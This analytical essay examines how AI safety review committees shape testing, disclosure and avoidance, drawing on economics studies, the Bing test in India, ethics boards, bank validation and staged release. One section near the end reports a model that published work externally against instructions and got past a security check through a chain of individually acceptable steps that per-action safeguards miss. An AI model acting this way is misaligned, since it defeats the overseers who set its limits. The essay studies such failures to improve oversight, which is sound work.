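With the shorter delay, the team prefers the thorough test whether or not testing is compulsory. With the longer delay, it skips testing if it can and otherwise chooses the weak test. The length of the delay after a bad result therefore still matters when testing is compulsory, because it affects how thoroughly the team tests.

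The rule also works only if launching is worth more to the team than the test costs. A team whose model was worth $2 million would drop the model rather than spend $3 million on the test, or might look for a way to avoid the committee.

### When sellers must disclose what they find

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, with sellers in place of the team and buyers in place of the committee. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) assumed that testing was free and reached a result they called paradoxical: a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary and everyone knows that tests are free, buyers will suspect a silent seller of hiding something, so the seller does better to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose every result, a silent seller who obeys it has not tested,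 and buyers have less reason to assume the worst.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that each have their own cost of testing. A firm doesn't know how much harm its product will cause, but it can pay to find out exactly and can prove the answer to consumers. Consumers can't observe whether a firm has tested.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a product is equally likely to be fairly safe or dangerous. A firm earns $16 million if consumers know its product is safe, $4 million if they know it is dangerous, and $9 million if they know only the average risk. If the firm must disclose what it finds, it earns an average of $10 million by testing, just $1 million more than by not testing.

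If disclosure is voluntary, the firm will publish good results and hide bad ones. Consumers will become suspicious of silent firms, which might then earn about $7 million each. A firm that tests earns either $16 million or $7 million, an average of $11.5 million, so testing is now worth $4.5 million. The right to stay silent encourages firms to test because it makes bad results less costly and not testing less profitable.

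Consumers therefore get more good news under voluntary disclosure but don't hear the bad news. Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple condition for telling which. The two rules are equivalent if firms must compensate everyone they harm, however careful they were, because consumers then have no reason to worry about the risk. This equivalence is little help with catastrophic risks from AI, since a company could not pay for all the damage.

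Mandatory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could also regulate testing perfectly, but regulators know too little to do that. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but don't require tests for a heavier rider or tests of how long the brake cables last. A company's own committee has an advantage over regulators because it can order a test immediately. But it can't order a test that nobody has thought of, such as one for sycophancy before the GPT-4o launch.

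Extra testing can also be wasteful. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to gather information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. In the example above, the information is worth $2 million to society if demand is linear. A firm would spend $4 million on the test if it could stay silent about the result, but not even $1.5 million if it had to disclose it.

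Shavell's result depends on the seller and buyer starting with the same information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) drops that assumption. In its example, a homeowner already suspects that underground water threatens her house's foundations. If she has to disclose a surveyor's findings, she may prefer not to hire a surveyor, so that buyers will assume her house is average. Owners of sound houses may pay for unnecessary surveys.

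This version fits an AI laboratory better, because developers usually know better than the committee where a model's problems are. They are therefore most likely to skip the tests whose results they already fear. Letting teams keep bad results private would not simply solve the problem. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, mandatory disclosure still leads to better outcomes, partly because a buyer can't repair a fault that the seller has hidden.

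### How much evidence to demand

A committee also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, studied this question with drug approval in mind. In their model, a company pays for research bit by bit, and everyone sees the results. The company gains equally from approval whether the drug is good or bad. The evaluator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one, but pays nothing for the research. The evaluator approves the drug once the estimated chance that it is good reaches an upper limit, and the company gives up if the estimate falls to a lower one.

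A higher standard for approval makes the company give up sooner, because success becomes less likely and more expensive. An evaluator who can always ask for more evidence tends to ask for too much, since the company pays for it. Henry and Ottaviani show that both sides benefit if the evaluator commits in advance to a more lenient standard, because the company then does more research.

This qualifies the earlier point about defaults. A drug without evidence stays off the market, but a strict standard still discourages research because the company can abandon the drug. In the earlier arithmetic, B is small in this case. A frontier laboratory is unlikely to abandon its flagship model, so the effect should be weaker for that model than for a side project or a small company's adaptation of someone else's model.

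The argument for leniency also has limits. If research is free and delay does no harm, Henry and Ottaviani find that an evaluator who commits to a standard makes no errors, while a company with authority over the process gets too many harmful drugs approved. Leaving the company in control is often better when research is expensive or delay does harm. They also describe a related model by McClellan in which the best policy is to lower the standard when the evidence starts to look bad, so that the company doesn't give up. That would be an alarming way to review an AI model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Economic models like these weigh harm to users against the company's gains, and a possible catastrophe could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

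The conclusion can reverse when tests are inexpensive. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models someone who investigates a question in secret and at no cost, then reports to an audience that can verify only some claims. The audience can't see how thorough the investigation was, so it assumes the worst that is consistent with each claim. An investigator who can prove only that a project has at least a 50% chance of being good will stop investigating once that chance is exactly 50%. The audience learns most if only certainty is credible, because the investigator then has to discover the whole truth.

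These two results differ largely because of the cost of research. A committee can probably demand a great deal from automated evaluations without discouraging anyone from testing, because they cost little to repeat. It should be more careful about open-ended requests for laboratory studies, and say in advance what result would satisfy it.

A team that chooses its own tests may also choose ones that are easy to pass. *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), models a seller who picks a test in private. Every test has some chance of producing no result, so the seller can claim that a failed test was inconclusive. They find that sellers tend to choose simple pass/fail tests with a pass mark that is too low, and that a regulator could make the results more informative by setting a minimum standard. Other things being equal, though, sellers prefer accurate tests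 to noisy ones.

An AI team could hide a bad result in much the same way, by blaming it on a software fault. But DeMarzo and colleagues assume that buyers pay less when a seller discloses nothing. A committee that accepts "inconclusive" without asking for another attempt imposes no such penalty, so the team can hide a bad result more easily than a seller could.

### The fear of written findings

A bad result can be expensive even if the committee does nothing about it, because plaintiffs and regulators may read the report. If a written finding adds $10 million in expected legal costs to the $10 million delay, the average saving from the test drops from $1.6 million to $0.8 million, and a team that would have tested no longer does. Any expected legal cost above $7.5 million would be enough to deter the team from testing.

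In *AI Governance Toolkit*, Galusha, a lawyer at the financial technology company Chime, writes that companies used to avoid documenting risks in their governance programmes because they feared litigation. Galusha thinks modern programmes should record both the risks and the reasons for accepting them, since AI will always make some mistakes. The toolkit's model policy requires companies to keep these records for at least ten years. The claim about past programmes is one practitioner's account rather than a survey finding, but a company lawyer is well placed to notice such a habit.

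Some of the most detailed public allegations concern Meta's research on children's safety in virtual reality and on social media, not tests of AI models. In September 2025, six current and former employees alleged that, after Meta came under congressional scrutiny in 2021, it used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), internal documents advised researchers to avoid terms such as "illegal". Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents the six, says the company told researchers to stop asking questions about harm.

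A U.S. Senate letter (2025) to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Researchers reportedly could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image, and Meta turned down proposals to study those topics. Its legal staff reportedly gave "regulatory concerns" as a reason, including a wish to avoid actual knowledge that children were using the platform.

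The US law on children's online privacy places duties on general-audience services that have actual knowledge that a user is under 13, which gives companies a reason not to find out. In a letter that Grassley (2026), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, forwarded to Meta, lawyers for two of the six employees allege that the company expressly told the men to avoid research that could make it liable under this law. They also allege that Meta dismissed both men in retaliation. Meta had told one of them that it was eliminating his role in a reorganisation.

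Meta rejects the allegations. Dani Lever, a spokeswoman, told the Washington Post that they relied on cherry-picked examples to support a "predetermined and false narrative" and that Meta stood by its research team's work.

Judges have reached different conclusions about related evidence. In a separate case about teenagers' mental health, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove" and "block" parts of their research to limit the company's liability. She ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

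In June 2026, a federal magistrate judge in other litigation ruled that lawyers' messages about changes to a slide deck remained privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The following month, the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams's ruling at that stage. The court found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had sided with Meta.

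If the allegations are accurate, this case differs from the simple model because the researchers wanted to investigate and the company's lawyers stopped them. The U.S. Senate letter says researchers turned to reviews in Meta's app store for evidence they could not collect directly. So a company can have a strong incentive to avoid bad news even if its testers want to look for it.

Recent verdicts could lead companies to test less or to test more. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and awarded the state $375 million. Meta also lost a Los Angeles case that month, and one of the plaintiff's lawyers said it was important to get internal documents into the public record, according to Fortune (2026). An executive might conclude that doing no research is safer. But Williams's ruling shows that an attempt to limit the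 record can itself become evidence, which would make it riskier to leave a flaw undiscovered.

### Safeguards before the answer

A company can reduce the consequences of a bad result by adding safeguards before it knows whether it needs them. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, the third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, set protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. OpenAI has also sometimes added safeguards before establishing that a model needed them.

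With the safeguards already in place, a bad result brings fewer new demands. In the earlier example, suppose this cuts the cost of a finding from $25 million to $2 million. The test now saves an average of $2.24 million, so the team runs it. But good safeguards also reduce the damage from an undetected flaw. If that cost falls from $30 million to $10 million, the test saves only $0.64 million and the team skips it again. Skipping it is less worrying than before because the safeguards limit the harm, but the company could miss signs that the model is approaching the next threshold.

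Precaution also makes a clean result more valuable. If the safeguards cost $5 million in lost business and a clean result would let the company remove them, the thorough test has a 92% chance of saving that money. The team would have a good reason to test, but also a reason to test badly, because missing a flaw would bring the same reward as correctly finding none.

Bar-Gill and Porat consider a similar case, in which a buyer treats a whole house for termites without knowing whether it has any. This makes sense if the treatment is cheap compared with the damage it might prevent. The filters on Opus 4 covered a narrow range of requests, so most users lost very little. For its threshold on automated AI research, Anthropic had no precaution with such a small downside.

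### Little direct evidence from laboratories

No leading laboratory appears to have published a record of the tests its staff considered and decided not to run. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether stricter review has reduced optional testing.

The closest evidence that a bad result discourages testing is Anthropic's admission that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold. But that admission concerns how the company interpreted results, and it could have run just as many tests while becoming more reluctant to draw a conclusion from them. OpenAI executives insisted on fast tests before the Hugging Face breach, but that is evidence of deadline pressure, which would shorten testing even if a bad result had no consequences.

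The extra cyber test that OpenAI's staff built for Astra is a weak counterexample, because OpenAI was already restricting the model and further tests could justify relaxing the restrictions as well as keeping them. A stronger counterexample would be a team that volunteered for a harder test after its model had comfortably passed the existing ones.

Evidence is also lacking on the motives of safety researchers. Many of them took the job to find dangerous behaviour, and a striking discovery may help their careers. The prospect of a bad result may therefore discourage them less than it discourages whoever controls the budget and the launch schedule.

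Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 may offer a test of the theory. If fear of the consequences had been holding back evaluations of automated AI research, the company should have run more of them, or pushed its models harder, after it removed the most burdensome consequences. To check this, Anthropic would need to compare its optional tests before and after the change and account for its models' growing capabilities, which were a good reason to test more under either policy.

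## Working around the committee

A team that skips an optional test still has to bring its model to the committee. Staff who find the review slow or unpredictable can keep the whole project out of it, and most ways of doing so don't require lying.

### How people avoid a review

The easiest way to work around the committee is to use a tool that nobody has approved. An analyst who has waited a month for permission to use a chatbot can open one on a personal phone, and the company may find out only when something goes wrong.

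A team can also call a launch an experiment. Many companies require fewer formalities for experiments, which is sensible when a trial involves ten colleagues. But 50,000 customers in a "pilot" face much the same risks as they would after a launch.

Where review depends on a project's size, a team can avoid it by splitting the project. For example, if a committee reviews only projects that affect more than 10,000 customers, a team with 24,000 customers can roll out its model as three regional projects of 8,000 each. Small updates at AI laboratories can similarly fail to trigger a review, though usually nobody intends this.

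If several people have the authority to approve a project, staff soon learn which of them is easiest to persuade.

Unpredictable reviews may lead teams to avoid a committee more than slow ones do. Suppose one committee always takes four weeks, while another finishes nine reviews out of ten in two weeks but takes twelve weeks for the tenth. The second committee is faster on average, at three weeks. But a team with five weeks until launch can rely on the first committee, and has a 10% chance of missing its date with the second.

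The decision to avoid a review resembles the decision to skip a test. If the review costs the team R, the company catches avoiders with probability q, and the penalty costs the team F, then the team gains from avoiding the committee when

R > q × F

Suppose a review costs a team $200,000 in delay, the company catches one in 20 teams that avoid review, and the penalty is worth $1 million. The expected penalty is only $50,000, so a team saves money by avoiding review. The company could change this by reducing the cost of a review to the team below $50,000, or by catching more than one in five teams that avoid it.

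### Review boards in practice

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science about how their organisations govern it. They contacted 35 people and held the interviews between July and September 2023. Eight interviewees worked in industry and three each in universities, government and nonprofits. Five worked in technology, four in health, three in finance and five in other fields.

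Eight of the 17 had what the researchers call an algorithm review board, an internal committee that reviews and oversees algorithms, including AI. The boards varied widely.

| Board | What it reviews | Who decides | How members join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government | Projects according to risk | The board has no power to decide | They volunteer |
| Technology | Documentation | The board has no power to decide | They volunteer |
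| Health, first | Everything | Majority vote | They volunteer |
| Health, second | Documentation | Unanimous vote | They volunteer |
| Health, third | Everything | The co-chairs | Part of the job |
| Health, fourth | Whatever developers ask it to review | The board has no power to decide | They volunteer |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, in more depth where the risk is higher | Consensus | Part of the job |

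A developer can avoid the fourth health board by not asking it for a review, but would have to hide a model altogether to avoid the finance boards.

Review times varied just as much. One finance interviewee said low-risk models could get approval almost instantly and complex ones in two weeks to a month. A health interviewee said the process could take more than a year for tools used with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

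When asked what makes internal governance work, ten interviewees mentioned fitting it into bodies or methods the organisation already had. Finance staff, for instance, described adding algorithm review to their existing risk management. Six interviewees mentioned support from leaders, six receptive developers, and six an existing culture of regulation. Four mentioned openness about where the organisation uses AI, four staff education, and two human review of high-risk decisions. Convenience also seems to matter. One organisation had required all its developers to present their reports to the board, but switched to written reviews when the meetings became too hard to schedule.

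Money was the most common obstacle, mentioned by 13 of the 17 people. Seven said their organisations saw governance as losing money because it slowed development. Two people in finance and health, though, said their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive. Extra bureaucracy, teaching staff the rules, monitoring AI after launch, and dealing with vendors were each mentioned by seven people. Six said it was hard to hold anyone responsible, especially where the board could not block a project, and five said boards struggled with large or fast-moving projects. Four worried that governance could be mere marketing.

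Four interviewees said that a single person could approve algorithms. This arrangement was quick and made responsibility clear, but interviewees worried about conflicts of interest, overwork and the influence of one personality. A committee of people from different departments is probably harder to win over through friendship.

Almost nobody in the study could define success for a board. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or overdue findings, and two interviewees wanted to count the mistakes that reviewers caught, but no board had set a clear threshold. The study therefore can't show whether the boards made models safer. Governance staff were often among the first to lose their jobs, because preventing a disaster didn't improve their performance figures.

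Hadley and colleagues report friction and weak enforcement, but no case in which staff bypassed a board. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the sample was small and deliberately selected, and people may not volunteer such stories about their own workplaces. Only three interviewees discussed using generative AI (models that produce text, images or code), so most of the study's lessons come from older kinds of model. With generative AI, staff can start a project without building anything and without the board ever seeing it.

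### Unapproved AI at work

The best figures on unapproved use come from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which Nicole Gillespie's team at the University of Melbourne ran with the consultancy KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive company information to free public tools, and 57% hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

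These figures don't directly measure how many people avoid a committee. Someone who uploads a customer list to a chatbot has broken a rule about data, whether or not a committee had approved the chatbot. Someone who hides their use of AI may be afraid of looking lazy. Only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so many people may never have had a review to avoid. On the other hand, some people who broke rules probably didn't admit it when surveyed.

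Security companies publish figures too, often from logs of their customers' network traffic. Logs don't depend on anyone's honesty, but they miss personal phones and don't show whether a manager had agreed to the use. The companies also sell products that detect or block unapproved tools, so they have a reason to exaggerate the problem. AI use has grown a lot since the Melbourne survey closed, so even its figures are only a rough guide to 2026.

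### Microsoft's Bing test in India

Large companies can avoid a review as well. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, with capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. It said the process had covered models including GPT-4.

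In late 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Some of them seem to have had trouble with the chatbot (Fortune, 2023), and one complained about it on a Microsoft forum that November. The chatbot's behaviour became widely known in February 2023, when it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him.

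Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, disclosed the Indian test in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024. He said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft's wider release.

Microsoft's account has changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That may be true of the first tests, but it doesn't establish which model Indian users were given two years later. In the 2024 report, the Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety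 board had approved it. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, the company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

OpenAI's statement in the 2024 report defended its safety record in general but did not address the Indian test. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in a New Yorker article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, report that an employee stopped the director Tasha McCauley after a board meeting to ask whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time. The test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

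It's still unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test, and when. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against it. If so, somebody there knew about the plan in advance, which is hard to reconcile with the safety board learning of the test from complaints about Bing.

Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. If that's right, the review Microsoft avoided was probably not overly strict. But the board sometimes withheld approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

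The Indian test produced a warning months before the wider launch. A review beforehand might have required someone to collect complaints and report them to the board. Without that, the warning stayed on a public forum, and both companies had to reassure the public after Roose's conversation.

### Research ethics boards

Research ethics boards decide whether studies on people may go ahead. American universities and hospitals have had these boards, known there as institutional review boards, under federal rules since the 1970s, so researchers have had decades to study and criticize them.

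The delays can be long even for safe research. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described submitting a single observational study to the review boards of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. One board exempted the study, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants. Since 2020, US rules have generally required a single board to review a federally funded study that runs at several sites, which should prevent the worst of these delays and inconsistencies.

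Boards may also reject proposals for reasons other than risk. In an experiment published in 1985, Stephen Ceci and colleagues sent made-up proposals to 157 university boards. Participants would have been treated identically in every proposal, but some proposals dealt with politically sensitive subjects, and boards were twice as likely to reject those. A researcher who expects this has a good reason to choose a less sensitive topic. Nobody can count the studies that are never proposed, so claims about self-censorship rest mostly on researchers' own accounts.

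The evidence about people who break the rules is better. Brian Martinson and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 US scientists with government health funding and published the results in 2005. Of these scientists, 0.3% admitted ignoring major requirements for research on people in the previous three years, and 7.6% admitted getting round minor ones. The true share among scientists who study people is probably higher, because the sample included many who don't. Scientists seem much more willing to get round minor requirements than to ignore major ones. A company might see the same pattern if its staff agree with the main purpose of a review but resent the details.

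Much less is known about how much harm ethics boards prevent. A 2011 review of the research by Abbott and Grady found a lot of evidence on how boards differ but very little on how well they protect people. Hadley and colleagues overstate that evidence when they cite the review to support their claim that ethics boards "have been proven to better ensure the safety" of participants. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still recommending that officials look for ways to measure the boards' effectiveness.

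An AI committee could easily end up in the same position, able to count its reviews and delays but not the accidents it prevented. Its rulings will probably also be inconsistent, since AI reviewers also have to turn vague standards into decisions. If two divisions of a company have their own reviewers, teams have a reason to launch through the division whose reviewers are known to be lenient.

The comparison with ethics boards is weaker in other ways. An ethics board normally approves a written plan before research starts, but an AI model can change every few weeks and people can use it in ways nobody planned. Three of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees reported using ethics boards in connection with AI, and none thought they were enough. Interviewees pointed out that the boards cover only research, often exempt data projects, and are not designed to monitor a product for years after launch.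 A study also mainly endangers its participants, while a dangerous AI model could harm millions of people who have never used it. A delay of 286 days might therefore be reasonable for a model that can help make a weapon, even if it would be absurd for a questionnaire.

### Model validation at banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. Validation checks whether such a model works as intended and where it is unreliable. For 15 years, the main US guidance was a 2011 document from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026, the two agencies and a third regulator replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

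The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. It also describes an inventory of the models a bank is using or developing. Validation generally happens before a model's first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limits and consider controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

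This exception gives a team in a hurry a legitimate alternative to avoiding review, and it leaves a record that the model has not been validated. But "urgent" can be interpreted broadly, and if a bank grants the exception for most launches, validation before first use has become optional.

The guidance also lets banks treat some models as immaterial, based on their purpose and how much depends on them. A bank may then only need to identify such a model and monitor whether it becomes more important. This saves reviewers' time, but it also gives teams a reason to describe a model as minor or split it into several smaller ones. The Federal Reserve partly addresses splitting by advising banks to also assess the combined risk of their models, including how they depend on each other and on the same data or assumptions. In the earlier example, a reviewer who added up the three regional projects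 would have counted 24,000 customers.

A company can also take a model out of review by narrowing what it counts as a model. The 2026 guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG tells banks that the narrower definition allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping", or removing many items from the list of models. That may be a good use of time for spreadsheets, but it would be a serious mistake for AI agents. The guidance doesn't recommend it, and instead tells banks to use their ordinary risk management to choose suitable controls for whatever it doesn't cover.

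US supervisors also now describe the guidance as unenforceable. A bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to comply, but supervisors can still act if it manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. For now, banks, which perhaps have the most experience of reviewing models, have no specific federal validation guidance for the AI tools their staff are most likely to start using on their own.

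The inventory is probably the most useful thing for AI companies to copy, because auditors can compare it with what staff are actually running. Effective challenge and the advice on vendors' products also apply to AI companies. A bank may not get a vendor's code or data, but under the guidance, someone should still validate the product and monitor its performance. A company that adapts someone else's AI model is in the same position.

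Banks' way of checking whether a model was right doesn't work as well for frontier AI models. After a few years of comparing predicted loan defaults with actual ones, a bank knows a lot about its model's errors. A company can do the same for an AI tool that sorts invoices, but it can't wait for outcomes to learn how often a frontier model helps someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Bank models also have a stated purpose, so a validator can notice when someone uses one for something else. That is harder with a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses from its first day.

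### Too strict, or not enforced?

Defenders of strict review can reply that avoidance is weak evidence that the rules are too strict, because staff who face no consequences for bypassing a committee may bypass even a quick and reasonable one. On this view, relaxing the rules would reward the people who broke them and give careful teams less reason to comply.

A company could find out which explanation fits by comparing how often staff avoid fast and slow reviews. If they avoid a one-day review about as often as a three-month one, delay is probably not the reason. Delay probably is the reason if they register nearly all their small projects but hide the ones that face long reviews. The company would first have to find the hidden projects by checking its inventory against payments to AI vendors, network logs and records of who has access to which models. It couldn't rely on cases that come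 to light by accident, like the Indian test, because they aren't a fair sample.

An experiment would show more clearly why teams leave projects unregistered. The company could speed up reviews for a randomly chosen group of teams, check a second group more often for unregistered projects, and leave a third group alone. Fewer unregistered projects in the first group would suggest that teams were avoiding burdensome reviews, while fewer in the second would suggest that enforcement had been too weak, and both could be true. The company should first survey staff briefly, because some may not know that they have to register projects, and neither faster reviews nor more frequent checks would be the obvious remedy for that.

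The committee could also review a random sample of the projects that avoided it. If it would have passed 97 out of 100 without changes, it is probably reviewing too many harmless projects. If 30 had serious faults, the company would have a strong case for better enforcement, even if the review was also too slow.

On the public evidence, the Bing test looks more like a case of weak enforcement than of excessive burden. The safety board reportedly let the wider release go ahead even after it learned of the breach. But nobody has explained publicly why Microsoft didn't wait for approval or how long the review would have taken. The study at 43 clinics is a better example of excessive burden, since some of the boards' demands would have made the study riskier.

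## Restricting access to a model, and what it does to testing

Microsoft's test of Bing in India was a limited release that reportedly went ahead without the safety board's approval. A committee can also order a limited release itself. If a test result worries its members but doesn't justify blocking the model, they can restrict it to a research team, staff or a few trusted customers. This reduces the number of people who can misuse the model or suffer from its mistakes, but also the number who might notice its faults.

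### What a smaller group of users changes

Suppose a model has a serious fault that appears once in 20,000 sessions, and people notice and report one in ten of these failures. On average, the fault will cause ten failures before the company hears about it, however many people have access. That takes about 100 days if staff run 2,000 sessions a day, and about five hours if the public runs a million a day.

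If the company needs a day to withdraw the model after finding the fault, the public will suffer another 50 failures in that time, while staff will probably suffer none. Restricting access to staff therefore cuts the total from about 60 failures to about ten, but the company learns of the fault three months later than it would with a public release. Better monitoring reduces this delay. If monitors catch half the failures, the company will find the fault after about 20 days of staff use and two failures.

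This calculation doesn't account for the differences between how staff and other people use the model. Engineers may quickly find a fault that affects long programming tasks, but they are unlikely to ask for help with a fraud or confide in the model every night for a month. Some faults therefore won't appear among staff, however long the company waits.

### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". The argument for it has five premises:

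1. No fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.
2. Real use reveals some of the failures that tests miss.
3. The company will notice these failures while few people have access.
4. It can stop or reverse the release before they do much harm.
5. What it learns will make the next, wider release safer.

If all five are true, a company should start with a small group, watch closely and widen access in steps.

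There is good evidence that real use reveals failures that tests miss. GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's tests had missed, became obvious within days of the model's full release. It is less certain that the company will notice these failures. A user in India complained publicly about Bing's chatbot months before its wider launch, but the complaint had no effect.

The size of each step matters too. A run of 1,000 sessions without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so a company that then allows 10,000 sessions should be prepared for about 30 failures. If it went straight to ten million, it would risk about 30,000. Tenfold steps keep the figure at about 30 each time, provided that the earlier users resemble the later ones and the company stops to fix what it finds.

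The main objection to gradual release is that some harms can't be undone. Finding a fault may justify thirty rude or misleading answers, but it would not justify giving thirty people working instructions for a biological weapon. A company can withdraw a model from its servers, but it can't make people forget what they learned from it or recover weights that someone has copied. A small release is also unlikely to reveal a very rare failure, so the first warning might come only when millions of people have access.

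Gradual release is arguably better than holding a model back and then giving it to everyone at once, but that doesn't show that the company should start releasing it. When the possible harms can't be undone, the company has to justify release with safeguards and deliberate attempts to break them, because by the time users discover a problem, the harm may already have happened.

### What OpenAI learned from its own staff

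OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a limited release of a model inside the company. OpenAI had designed the general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and it had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

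Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes got around it. In one case it published work outside the company despite instructions to share the results only internally. In another, it got past a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. Safeguards that judge one action at a time are poor at catching this kind of behaviour.

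OpenAI halted access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. Staff checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its mistake in a replay, so an uneventful replay doesn't prove that a safeguard worked.

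Limited access then resumed. Several weeks later, OpenAI had not seen the model seriously circumvent the new safeguards.

This is fairly good evidence for gradual release, since OpenAI noticed the failures, stopped, and used them to improve its tests. But it doesn't report how many people used the model, how many failures they saw or how long the halt lasted, so it's hard to tell how much use it took to find the problems. The unauthorised publication also happened while the model was working on a public benchmark in an internal evaluation, not during ordinary staff work. OpenAI might have found some of these failures earlier with longer and more realistic tests, and it now recommends tests as long as the tasks people give a model.

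The same case shows how quickly an action can become irreversible. OpenAI soon withdrew what the model had published, but other people had already used the method in their own work. The method was a harmless way to train small language models faster. If the model had published a dangerous technique, withdrawing it would have been just as ineffective at preventing its use.

When the new monitor pauses a session, the user can also examine the alert and let the model continue if the alarm was false. But the user often wants the task finished, which may affect their judgment. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. That is reasonable, because staff soon learn to ignore a monitor that is usually wrong.

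### Replaying old conversations

A company can learn some of what real use would reveal before anyone has access. OpenAI predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour by having it answer old conversations, a method called Deployment Simulation. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of bad behaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones.

Committees often need to know whether a kind of bad behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues looked at behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Where they could compare the simulation with the difficult prompts OpenAI was already using, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, while the prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

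The simulation did less well against the much simpler method of assuming that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. It came closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours but was no more accurate overall, partly because GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many respects. Eleven behaviours did change substantially, and the simulation was closer on eight of those. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a committee most needs it.

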